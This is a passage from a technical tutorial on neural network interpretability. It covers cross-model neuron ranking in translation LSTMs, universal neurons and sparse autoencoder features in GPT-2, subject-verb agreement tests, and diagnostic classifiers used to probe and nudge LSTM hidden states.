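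Later steering experiments included comparisons that the 2017 samples lacked. Du and colleagues steered Llama towards a given tone and compared the results with those from no intervention, a random direction, a wrong tone and the opposite tone. A language model acting as a blind judge chose the steered text in 92.8 per cent of comparisons, and 98.7 per cent of the steered outputs kept the requested sentiment.

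Even a well-tested direction may have different effects in different contexts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction along which steering, in simple contexts, made a model more likely to answer yes to factual questions. For questions about chakras, the same intervention had opposite effects in an empty context and after a full conversation. Radford and colleagues' clamped samples were all product reviews, the only kind of text their model had seen, so they can't show whether the unit would control the tone of other kinds of text.

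## Ranking units across separately trained translation models

Radford and colleagues needed labelled reviews to find the sentiment neuron, and a search that relies on labels can only find properties that someone has thought to label. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) developed a search that doesn't need labels. They reasoned that if several models each develop a similar unit, that unit probably does something the task requires.

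### Correlating units between models

Separately trained models don't number their units in the same way. Unit 12 in one model may behave like unit 407 in another, or like unit 407 with its sign reversed. The analyst therefore runs all the models on the same text and compares each unit's values with those of every unit in the other models. The measure is the Pearson correlation,

$$\rho(x,y) = \frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)(y_t-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)^2 \,\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2}}$$

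which runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the units' scale and average. The score of unit $i$ in model $m$ is its highest correlation, in absolute value, with any unit $j$ of any other model:

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|$$

Suppose that three small models, A, B and C, read the same six tokens:

| Unit | the | law | ( | draft | ) | passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
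| A1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| A3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The best matches for model A's units, in absolute value, are:

| Unit | Best match in B | Best match in C | MaxCorr |
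|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (brackets) | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| A2 (position) | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| A3 (no clear pattern) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

A1 ranks first because B1 is its mirror image. A3 still scores 0.50 because six tokens are few enough for unrelated units to match by chance.

Bau and colleagues also tried three other rankings. MinCorr finds a unit's best match in each other model and scores the unit by the lowest of those correlations, so it favours units that appear in every model. In the example it puts A2 first, with 0.93, and A1 second, with 0.63. LinReg predicts a unit from all the units of another model and ranks it by the prediction error. It would recover A1 perfectly from model C, since A1 = C1 + C2. SVCCA, which ranks directions instead of units, reduces each model's activations to the principal components that account for 99 per cent of the variance, then finds pairs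 of directions, one in each model, that correlate as strongly as possible.

### Erasing the top and bottom of the list

Bau and colleagues trained LSTM encoder-decoders, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation while consulting the encoder's hidden states. Some models translated United Nations documents from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and others only copied the English. The researchers trained three models for each of the six target languages, counting English, on different sets of 500,000 sentences, for a total of 18 models. They then ranked the 500 units in the top layer of each encoder.

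To test a ranking, they ran the encoder as usual, set some of its units to zero at every word, and had the decoder translate from the rest. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. In an English–Spanish model, erasing the 50 top-ranked units lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points under all three unit rankings, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. Erasing just the top five SVCCA directions lowered it by 15 points. Other language pairs showed the same pattern.

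The decoder relies on the top units. But Bau and colleagues erased them after the encoder had finished reading, so the test doesn't show how much the encoder needs these units to process later words. The gap between top and bottom units could also partly reflect how much their values vary, since setting a unit to zero is a bigger change when its values vary widely.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, checked this last possibility with similar translation models. Erasing the top 50 units in the cross-model ranking, 2.5 per cent of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Rankings based on a unit's variance, or on its distance from the mean, shared less than 10 per cent of their top 50 with the cross-model ranking, and erasing their top units did less damage. Recurrence across models therefore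 identifies important units that these single-model measures miss. Dalvi and colleagues found the same pattern in LSTM language models, whose predictions worsened more when they erased units from the top of the ranking than from the bottom.

### What the top units encoded

Many of the top units tracked a word's position in the sentence. Position explained 92 per cent of the variance of one unit in the English–Spanish model and 88 per cent of another's. In that model, position explained more than 60 per cent of the variance of eight of MinCorr's top ten units, but only three of MaxCorr's. The top units under LinReg, which can draw on many units in the other model, mostly depended on the identity of the current word. This suggests that the models usually encode position in individual units, but that each distributes information about words across its units differently.

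Bau and colleagues also looked for units that detected whether a word was inside parentheses, quotes or brackets. In 13 of the 15 translation models, the best unit had an F1 score between 54 and 76 out of 100, while the next best scored 25 to 44. MaxCorr ranked these best units between 4th and 37th out of 500, but MinCorr ranked them between 34th and 117th. In the other two models, the best unit scored below 40 and the next best scored almost as high. So a property can have its own unit in most training runs but not in others, and MinCorr penalises such a unit, as it did A1.

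A unit in an English–Arabic model tended to be positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, including the irregular "held". It also made mistakes on plural nouns such as "videos". Similar units appeared in the other translation models, often with the opposite sign, with correlations as strong as −0.69 in a French model. The strongest correlation in a model that only copied English was −0.33. Copying doesn't require choosing a verb form, so the weaker correlation supports the idea that the task shapes which units develop.

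The method also found a unit that responded to numbers only at the start of a sentence, where they usually mark list items. An analyst probably would not think to label that property in advance.

### Setting units to change a translation

If a unit represents tense, changing its value should change the tense of the translation. Bau and colleagues used labelled sentences to find the units that best predicted a property of the translated word. They calculated each unit's average value for each version of the property, such as past and present, then set the unit to various points on the line through the two averages. They counted a change as successful if the corresponding word in the new translation had the desired property.

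| Change | Units set | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

At the best setting for tense, BLEU fell by about 2 points. Bau and colleagues suggest that number and gender were harder to change because the models distribute them over more units. Gender is also difficult in Spanish because a noun's gender is usually fixed, so the model may have to choose a different noun. In one example, the feminine "partes" became the masculine "partidos", which has a different meaning.

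Some of the settings were far outside the range of an LSTM's hidden values, which lie between −1 and 1. To change the tense of one sentence, Bau and colleagues set the unit to 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, which doesn't usually mark tense. These examples show that the decoder's output depends on the unit, but they give little evidence of how it uses the unit's ordinary values.

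### Ranking by classifier weights

Dalvi and colleagues combined the cross-model score with a supervised ranking. Their version of the score omits the absolute value, so a unit whose counterparts all have the opposite sign would rank low. For the supervised ranking, they trained a logistic regression to predict labels, such as parts of speech, from all the units. Its penalty, called the elastic net, adds the L1 penalty used to find the sentiment neuron to an L2 penalty:

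$$\lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2$$

They ranked the units for each label by the absolute size of their weights, and counted a unit as important for a label if its weight was among the largest that together made up 25 per cent of the label's total.

By this count, months of the year depended on a couple of units, and end-of-sentence marks and words such as "when" and "how" on fewer than ten. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each depended on several dozen units, and location names were also spread across many units. The categories that depended on few units contain only a few different words, so a unit can cover such a category by responding to those words. The "month" unit in one model also responded to "presidential".

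To test the supervised ranking, Dalvi and colleagues set all but 10 per cent of the units to zero in the classifier's input. When predicting English parts of speech from a translation model's units, the classifier scored 93.5 per cent with all the units, 69.8 per cent with the top ones and 15.8 per cent with the bottom ones. When they retrained the classifier on each group, the scores rose to 89.1 per cent for the top units and 80.6 per cent for the bottom ones. Most of the original gap therefore arose because the first classifier put little weight on the bottom units, which still contained much of the information. Giving each word its most common label scored 91.6 per cent, only slightly less than the classifier with all the units.

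Erasing the units that best predicted grammatical labels hurt translation less than erasing the units ranked highest across models, but more than erasing those ranked lowest.

### When a ranking misleads

Correlated units can distort both kinds of ranking. An L2 penalty spreads weight over units that carry the same signal. Five such units sharing a weight of 2 would get 0.4 each, and all would rank below a less useful unit with a weight of 0.5. An L1 penalty can give one of the five the whole weight and rank the other four at the bottom, though they are equally informative. The elastic net combines the two penalties, but its ranking depends on $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Dalvi and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed over a wide range of small values, so accuracy alone can't determine which ranking is right.

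Cross-model correlation has the opposite problem. All five units would score highly because each would match the same unit in another model, so copies of one signal could fill the top of the list.

A ranking can also look good because the classifier used to test it is good. To separate the two effects, Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested each ranking with more than one classifier. They compared Dalvi and colleagues' linear method with one that models each unit's values as a bell curve, using 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in multilingual transformers. In almost half of the cases, every ranking beat a random order, which beat every reversed ranking, as expected. In the others, one classifier did better with a random or even reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. When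 the classifiers could use only a few units, the linear one did better with the other method's ranking than with its own. Ranking methods therefore can't be compared by each classifier's accuracy on its own top units, and all the rankings have to be tested with the same classifier.

They also ranked units without a classifier, by the difference between their average values for each label. This ranking usually did worse than the others when tested with classifiers, but its top units changed the model's output most effectively when shifted towards their averages for a different label. In Spanish, shifting 50 units changed a word's gender while keeping the same basic word in 37 per cent of predictions. Setting those 50 units to zero never did. A small effect from erasing units therefore doesn't show that a ranking has missed the units a model uses.

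### Which neurons recur in GPT-2

With thousands of candidate units, we should expect some high correlations, and Bau and colleagues had no baseline to compare them with. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) supplied one in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, a study of transformer neurons, the units in the feed-forward layers. They computed correlations over 100 million tokens between neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. They then mixed the neurons in each layer at random and subtracted each neuron's best correlation with these mixtures from its best correlation with a real neuron. If the mixtures match a neuron as well as real neurons do, the models share the information but have no particular neuron for it.

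Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.27 per cent) beat this baseline by more than 0.5, averaged over the other models, compared with 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small. Many of these "universal" neurons had clear meanings, such as position, a single word, a plural noun or a comma in the previous token. Some were near-duplicates, including 105 that responded to the marker at the start of a text. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most network behaviours.

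A neuron's best correlations in the different GPT-2 models were usually close to one another, so MaxCorr and MinCorr would have given similar rankings. The two rankings diverged in Bau and colleagues' models, perhaps because those models also differed in their training data and target languages.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7 to 5.7 per cent between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, and more than 80 per cent of them stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next. Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, especially in the first layer, while zeroing all the others changed them little. This is surprising because there are about 16 times as many non-universal neurons, and the experiment would be worth repeating.

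### Which learned features recur

Researchers now ask the same question about features from sparse autoencoders, but they usually retrain only the autoencoder, which tests whether the tool gives consistent results on one model rather than whether separately trained models converge. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights and paired their features one to one. With about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent had a close match in the other run, and with about 33,000 on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42 per cent did. Many of the unmatched features had clear interpretations, so a feature with a clear interpretation may still be absent from the next run.

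Smaller dictionaries are more consistent. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8 per cent of features in dictionaries of 512 and 54.5 per cent in dictionaries of 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3 per cent for an autoencoder with 15 features. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap when training with an L1 penalty than with the newer TopK method, which keeps a fixed number of active features.

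Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. In a test much like Bau and colleagues' erasure experiment, removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. When they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although automatically generated descriptions of those features could still score well. Checking whether features recur across runs can therefore reveal meaningless features that look interpretable.

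Together, the unstable features covered much the same directions in each run, though the individual features differed, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions span the same plane. A ranking that matches features one by one would place these features near the bottom, although each run had recovered the plane itself.

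## Measuring long-distance dependencies with agreement tests

The translation studies ranked units first and then worked out what each one did, whereas researchers who study grammar in language models usually choose an ability, measure how well the network has it, and then look for the units responsible. If a network simply makes each verb agree with the nearest noun, it has no mechanism for tracking subjects, and a unit that seems to track them must be doing something else. The pattern of errors also narrows the search by showing on which sentences ablating a unit could make a difference.

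### The agreement task

In English, a present-tense verb takes one form with a singular subject and another with a plural one, as in "the boy greets" and "the boys greet". In the agreement task, a model reads the start of a sentence, such as "the boys near the car", and its answer counts as correct if

$$p(\text{greet} \mid \text{the boys near the car}) > p(\text{greets} \mid \text{the boys near the car})$$

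Here "car" is a singular intervening noun next to the verb, so a model that relies on nearby words will favour "greets". Below, "mismatched noun" means an intervening noun whose number differs from the subject's. The structure of the sentence connects a subject to its verb, however many words separate them.

A language model needs no extra training for this test, since it already assigns a probability to each verb form. It can pass even if it gives most of the probability to other words, because the test compares only the two forms.

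### Training on agreement and training on words

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million sentences with present-tense verbs from Wikipedia. They trained an LSTM with 50 units on 9 per cent of them to predict, from the words before the verb, whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong on only 0.83 per cent of the test sentences. But a version that received only the common nouns was wrong on just 4.2 per cent, so most of the sentences must have been easy.

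In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) found that 94.7 per cent of the sentences in their version of the test set had no noun between subject and verb that differed in number from the subject. A model that always made the verb agree with the nearest noun would therefore be about 95 per cent accurate without any knowledge of subjects.

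The other 5 per cent are more informative. Linzen and colleagues' network made errors on 4.1 per cent of sentences with one mismatched noun and on 17.6 per cent of those with four. On sentences with four, the noun-only version was wrong up to 84 per cent of the time. The network's error rate hardly rose with up to 15 words between subject and verb if none of them was a noun. Relative clauses raised it more. With one mismatched noun, the network was wrong on 3.2 per cent of sentences without a relative clause, on 9.9 per cent with a clause introduced by a word like "that", and on 25 per cent when that word was missing, as in "the landmarks this article lists here are".

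Linzen and colleagues trained a network of the same size only to predict the next word, and it did much worse. Its overall error rate was 6.78 per cent, higher than that of the noun-only version. They also tested a large language model from Google, with 8,192 units in each of two layers. On sentences with one mismatched noun, it was wrong 28.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.6 per cent for the small language model. They concluded that word prediction is not a sufficient training signal for learning agreement.

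Later results contradicted this conclusion. Kuncoro and colleagues trained a language model with 350 units and tuned its training settings carefully. The table below shows the percentage error rates for both language models, as given in Jia (2019), a post that summarises Kuncoro and colleagues' paper under the same title. The first row comes from Linzen and colleagues.

| Network | No mismatched noun | One | Four |
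|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units, trained on verb number | below 0.83 | 4.1 | 17.6 |
| 50 units, trained to predict words | 7 | 33 | 70 |
| 350 units, trained to predict words | 1.3 | 3.0 | 13.8 |

The number of units can't fully explain how well a model does on agreement, since Google's model had far more units and did badly. Kuncoro and colleagues found that the training text and settings also mattered. They report that models with 50 and 150 units differed by only about 10 per cent in perplexity, the exponential of the average $-\log p$, although the larger one was better at agreement. Verbs that follow a noun whose number differs from the subject's are so rare that a model can get most of them wrong with little effect on its average loss.

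Their best results came from a recurrent network that builds each phrase into a single vector as it reads. With four mismatched nouns, its error rate was 9.4 per cent when a separate parser supplied the sentence structure and 7.1 per cent when the network worked out the structure itself. However, its perplexity was worse than the ordinary LSTM's (77.9 against 72.6).

### Grammatical sentences without meaning

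A model could also choose "bark" after "dogs in the neighbourhood often" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To rule this out, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues tested language models on meaningless sentences in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They took sentences in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian from collections annotated for grammar, keeping only those with at least three words between the two words that have to agree. From each one they made nine more by replacing every noun, verb, adjective and other content word with a random word of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where "finds" still has to agree with "stays".

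They trained LSTMs on 90 million words of Wikipedia for each language and averaged the accuracy of the five models with the lowest perplexity. The table compares this average, in per cent, with the accuracy of two baselines. One always picks whichever of the two forms is more frequent in the training text, and the other is an LSTM that is limited to windows of five words.

| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
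|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences (number) | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |
| More frequent form, original | 54.6 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 60.2 |
| More frequent form, meaningless | 54.1 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 54.0 |
| Five-word LSTM, meaningless | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| LSTM, original | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, meaningless | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |

Accuracy fell on meaningless sentences but stayed well above the frequency baseline in every language. The full LSTM also beat the five-word LSTM by 7.5 points in Italian and 15.9 in English, but by only about three points in Hebrew and Russian. On average, only 3.6 to 4.5 words separated the two agreeing words, and some of the words in between were adjectives that showed the correct number, so part of this test doesn't need a long memory.

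Gulordava and colleagues gave the same Italian sentences to native speakers online and asked them to choose between the two forms. People were right on 94.5 per cent of the original sentences and 88.4 per cent of the meaningless ones, two to three points better than the LSTMs. Sentences that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models. But similar scores don't imply that people and networks learn agreement in the same way. Mitchell and Bowers (2020) found in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* that recurrent networks also learn agreement in sentence structures that no natural language has and that people struggle to process.

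Gulordava and colleagues also tested their English LSTM on Linzen and colleagues' sentences, and it performed nearly as well as the network trained directly to predict verb number. Lakretz and colleagues later examined this model, which has two layers of 650 units, to find the units that encode grammatical number.

### Copying the first or the nearest noun

The meaningless sentences keep the word order of the originals, so they can't reveal a shortcut based on position. The simplest such shortcuts are to copy the number of the nearest noun or of the first noun in the sentence. A test on "the boys near the car" can detect a model that copies the number of the nearest noun, "car", but not one that copies the number of the first noun, "boys", because that noun is the subject.

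Lakretz and colleagues tested the English model on sentences of this form in all four combinations of singular and plural. The last two columns show whether each shortcut would give the right verb.

| Start of sentence | Model's accuracy | Nearest noun | First noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2% | right | right |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | wrong | right |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | wrong | right |
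| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | right | right |

The model can't be matching the verb to the nearest noun, or it would score close to zero on the two middle rows. Matching the verb to the first noun would score 100 per cent on every row, so the model could still be mostly doing that.

The first-noun shortcut also matters for the Wikipedia results. Kuncoro and colleagues found that in around 80 per cent of the sentences with several mismatched nouns, the subject was also the first noun. They built a control set that broke this link and concluded that first nouns had confounded the LSTM's earlier results. A sentence such as "In the street, the boys near the car greet" suits this kind of control because matching the verb to either the first noun or the most recent noun gives "greets".

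Relative clauses contain a second subject and verb, so they can distinguish a network that copies the number of the nearest noun from one that copies the number of the first noun. Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, tested networks at two points in sentences like "The lion that the tigers ate". Before "ate", the next verb should be plural to agree with "tigers", so only copying the nearest noun gives the right answer. After "ate", the next verb should be singular to agree with "lion", so only copying the first noun does.

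Neither shortcut explained the errors. When Linzen and Leonard lengthened the clause to "that the hungry tigers" and "that the extremely hungry tigers", errors became more common before "ate" and less common after it. They concluded that the networks had learned to predict short relative clauses. As the clause went on, the networks behaved increasingly as if it had ended, even with "tigers" directly before the verb. In another set of sentences, mismatched nouns in prepositional phrases had little effect on the networks, which again rules out copying of the nearest noun.

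They also tested 384 people on sentences from an earlier psychology experiment. People and networks both made more errors when the subject was singular and the other noun plural than the other way round. But the networks made many more errors when the mismatched noun was in a relative clause than in a prepositional phrase, while people made slightly fewer. These networks were trained directly on verb number, so a language model might use a different shortcut.

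Language models also scored lower on other constructed tests than on Wikipedia sentences. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) automatically generated pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and reports that an LSTM language model did poorly on many of the constructions. Transformers still show some of the same weaknesses. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that language models do poorly on agreement in structures that people also find difficult, and suggests that the models may rely on specific patterns instead of a general rule. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) found that transformers reliably predict the errors people make because of mismatched nouns in prepositional phrases.

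### How far back LSTMs use context

An agreement test covers one dependency within one sentence. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) instead measured how much earlier text an LSTM language model uses across all its predictions. The researchers fed a trained model only the last $n$ tokens and compared its perplexity with its perplexity on the full text. Perplexity was within about 1 per cent of its full-text value at 150 tokens on news articles and 250 on Wikipedia. Changing the model's size and training settings didn't change this pattern.

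They then kept all the words but shuffled some of them. Shuffling the words within a 20-token stretch mattered only if the stretch was among the most recent 20 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect, but replacing those words with random ones did have an effect. So the model mainly used which words had occurred in the distant text, as a rough indication of the topic.

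The range also depended on the word being predicted. The model used only the last 10 tokens to predict determiners such as "the", but more than 200 to predict rare words. Khandelwal and colleagues didn't train their model on altered text, so some of the extra loss may come from unfamiliar input, and they treat the measured losses as upper bounds.

Most agreement dependencies fall within the range in which word order matters. Beyond that range, the average loss over all words could easily fail to show that one unit carries a fact over a long distance. If a model lost track of an opening quotation mark 60 words back, it would predict the closing mark less accurately, but its average loss would barely change. A long-range unit therefore needs to be tested on the specific predictions that depend on it.

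### What a good test set needs

A test should include every combination of singular and plural for the subject and the intervening noun, in equal numbers, and report accuracy on each combination separately. In the four-way test above, a model that always chose the plural verb and one that always matched the nearest noun would both average 50 per cent, but they would fail in different conditions. Lakretz and colleagues used 600 sentences per condition, so an accuracy of 87 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points either way if the sentences are independent. Gulordava and colleagues' 41 original English sentences give a margin of about 12 points. Sentences built from a small vocabulary are not fully independent, so 600 of them provide less information than 600 independent sentences would.

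The baseline for an agreement test can be well above 50 per cent, even though there are only two possible answers. In Linzen and colleagues' sentences, 68 per cent of the subjects were singular, so always answering "singular" would score 68 per cent. The baseline can also differ between two versions of the same sentences. In Gulordava and colleagues' English test, the LSTM scored higher on the original sentences than on the meaningless versions, but it beat the frequency baseline by only 15 points on the originals, compared with 32 on the meaningless versions. A 5-gram model or a rule that makes the verb agree with the first noun is often a more useful baseline than guessing.

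The singular and plural versions of a sentence should differ only in number. Even then, one verb form is usually more frequent. For example, "greet" is also the infinitive, which Lakretz and colleagues suggest makes the model favour the plural when it is unsure. *Learning from Context* (2026) changes only the subject's number, from "the key near the cabinets" to "the keys near the cabinets", and tests whether the preferred verb changes with it. A model that always prefers "are" would get half of the individual sentences right but none of the pairs.

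Word choice can affect accuracy as much as sentence structure does. In Lakretz and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 92.0 per cent for "the boys near the car" but 68.9 per cent when a name replaced the second noun, as in "the boys near Pat". Linzen and Leonard dropped five of their 32 sets of sentences because the networks made errors on them even without a mismatched noun. Four of the five contained rare words, which the networks had probably not learned well as singular or plural. A test set can also use invented nouns, as *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) does with "wug" and "wugs", so that the model cannot rely on having seen the subject with a particular verb.

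## Training classifiers on hidden states and intervening with them

An agreement test shows whether a language model picks the right verb, but not where the model keeps the subject's number while it reads the words in between. One way to find out is to train a diagnostic classifier, or probe, on the saved hidden states. *Diagnostic classifiers* (Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema, 2016) introduced the term. The classifier reads all the units at once, so it can find information that no single unit carries and that colouring text by one unit's activation would miss.

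### The procedure

The analyst starts with a hypothesis that gives a value $y_t$ at every step. For example, the hypothesis that a network stores the number of open brackets gives the values 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 for the string `(()())`. The analyst then freezes the network, runs it on many sequences, pairs each hidden state $h_t$ with its $y_t$, and fits a linear model, $\hat y_t = w \cdot h_t + b$, with the same $w$ and $b$ at every step. For a yes-or-no property, the model is a logistic regression, like the one used to find the sentiment neuron. The model should be simple so that it reads out what the network has computed instead of computing the property itself.

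Finally, the analyst tests the classifier on new sequences, preferably with structures missing from its training data. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows why this matters, using a small transformer trained on an agreement task. A probe for the number of intervening nouns had a positive $R^2$ on sentences like those it was trained on, but an $R^2$ of −12.3 on other sentences, far worse than always guessing the average. A probe for whether the subject was singular or plural was at least 99 per cent accurate on both kinds of sentence.

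### Two ways to do arithmetic

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, trained GRUs with 15 hidden units on expressions such as "(five minus (two plus three))". The networks read one word or bracket at a time and had to output the answer. The training expressions contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers. Most of the GRUs also handled the lengths left out of training, up to nine numbers, and their error grew slowly with length.

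There are two obvious strategies for this task. A network could work out each bracket separately, storing the subtotal of the outer bracket on a stack whenever a new bracket opens. Or it could keep one running total and add or subtract each number as it arrives. The running total also requires knowing whether the next number should be added or subtracted, which Hupkes and colleagues call the mode. The two strategies predict different values in the middle of an expression:

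| Word | Subtotal of current bracket | Running total | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | + |
| five | 5 | 5 | + |
| minus | 5 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 5 | − |
| two | 2 | 3 | − |
| plus | 2 | 3 | − |
| three | 5 | 0 | − |
| ) | 0 | 0 | − |
| ) | 0 | 0 | + |

The word "plus" leaves the mode at −, because adding 3 inside a subtracted bracket means subtracting it from the total.

Hupkes and colleagues trained linear classifiers for both strategies on the hidden states of their best GRU. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predicted values had a correlation of 0.95 with the true running totals and 0.52 with the true subtotals. The classifier for the mode was 98 to 100 per cent accurate on expressions with up to five numbers, and 93 per cent accurate on those with nine.

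However, the running total fit the network poorly on expressions in which each new bracket opens on the right, such as "(five minus (two plus (three minus one)))". This is odd because these expressions should be easy for a network with a running total, which never has to recall an earlier mode in them. The classifier's values also changed a little at every word, whereas a true running total changes only at numbers. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the GRU roughly follows the running-total strategy but takes in information more gradually. The comparison can only show which of the two hypotheses fits better, and the network may be doing something that neither describes.

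They also found that two of the 15 units changed sharply whenever the mode switched, but one of these had hardly any weight in the output layer.

### Where the subject's number goes wrong

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, applied the method to the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained. They labelled each saved state by whether the sentence's main verb was singular or plural, and trained separate classifiers on the hidden state, the cell state and the three gates of each layer. In the second layer, classifiers on the hidden and cell states averaged 90 and 91 per cent accuracy on sentences that the model completed correctly, but only 62 and 65 per cent on those it got wrong. In the first layer, they averaged 74 and 76 per cent on the correctly completed sentences.

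Those averages cover all the steps of a sentence, so they don't show when the network loses the number. To find out, Giulianelli and colleagues used sentences with the subject at step 0, a mismatched noun at step 3 and the verb at step 6. They trained a separate classifier on the second layer's cell state at each step, then tested every classifier at every step. If the network stored number the same way throughout, a classifier trained at one step would work at all the others.

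In correctly completed sentences, the classifiers from steps 1 to 5 worked well on one another's steps, though slightly less well at the mismatched noun. The classifiers from the subject and the verb worked poorly on other steps. The network therefore seems to represent number differently when it has just read a noun or verb than when it is carrying the number forward.

In wrongly completed sentences, accuracy was already lower at the first two steps, before the mismatched noun. After that noun, it fell below 50 per cent. Giulianelli and colleagues interpret this as a loss of information, but a classifier with no information would score about 50 per cent. A lower score means the classifier tends to predict the opposite grammatical number, which is consistent with the noun's number having replaced the subject's. Lakretz and colleagues later saw an extreme case in the same model. They trained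 a classifier at the subject, leaving out the two units most important for agreement, and its area under the curve (0.5 for guessing) fell to about zero around the mismatched noun.

Part of this pattern follows from how Giulianelli and colleagues sorted the sentences. The model chooses the verb by comparing $v_{\text{singular}} \cdot h$ with $v_{\text{plural}} \cdot h$ at the step before the verb, which is a linear readout of the hidden state. This readout is always wrong in the sentences the model got wrong, so low accuracy just before the verb is unsurprising. The low accuracy at the subject is more informative, because it suggests the model had stored some of these subjects badly from the start.

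### Nudging the state towards the correct number

Giulianelli and colleagues then used the classifiers to change the states. They stopped the LSTM just after the subject, computed the classifier's error $L$ with respect to the correct number, and moved the state a little in the direction that reduces it:

$$h' = h - \eta \nabla_h L$$

with $\eta = 0.5$. They did this for the hidden and cell states of both layers, then let the model read the rest of the sentence as usual.

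A state with two units shows what one such step does. Suppose the classifier has $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$, with high values meaning plural, and the state after a plural subject is $h = (-0.2, 0.4)$. Then $w \cdot h = -0.8$ and the classifier gives plural a probability of $\sigma(-0.8) = 0.31$, which is wrong. For the usual loss, $L = -\log p$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_h L = (p - 1)\,w = -0.69 \times (2, -1) = (-1.38,\ 0.69)$$

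so the new state is

$$h' = (-0.2, 0.4) - 0.5 \times (-1.38, 0.69) = (0.49,\ 0.055)$$

Now $w \cdot h' = 0.925$, and the probability of plural is 0.72. The state moved only along $w$, so anything that depends only on the perpendicular direction, (1, 2), is unchanged. If the classifier had already given plural a probability of 0.95, the step would have been about a fourteenth as long, so the method mostly changes states that the classifier misclassifies.

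The table gives the model's accuracy on Gulordava and colleagues' agreement test. The baseline accuracy is slightly below the published scores, and Giulianelli and colleagues could not explain the difference.

| Sentences | Without the nudge | With the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Original (41) | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless (369) | 70.7% | 75.6% |

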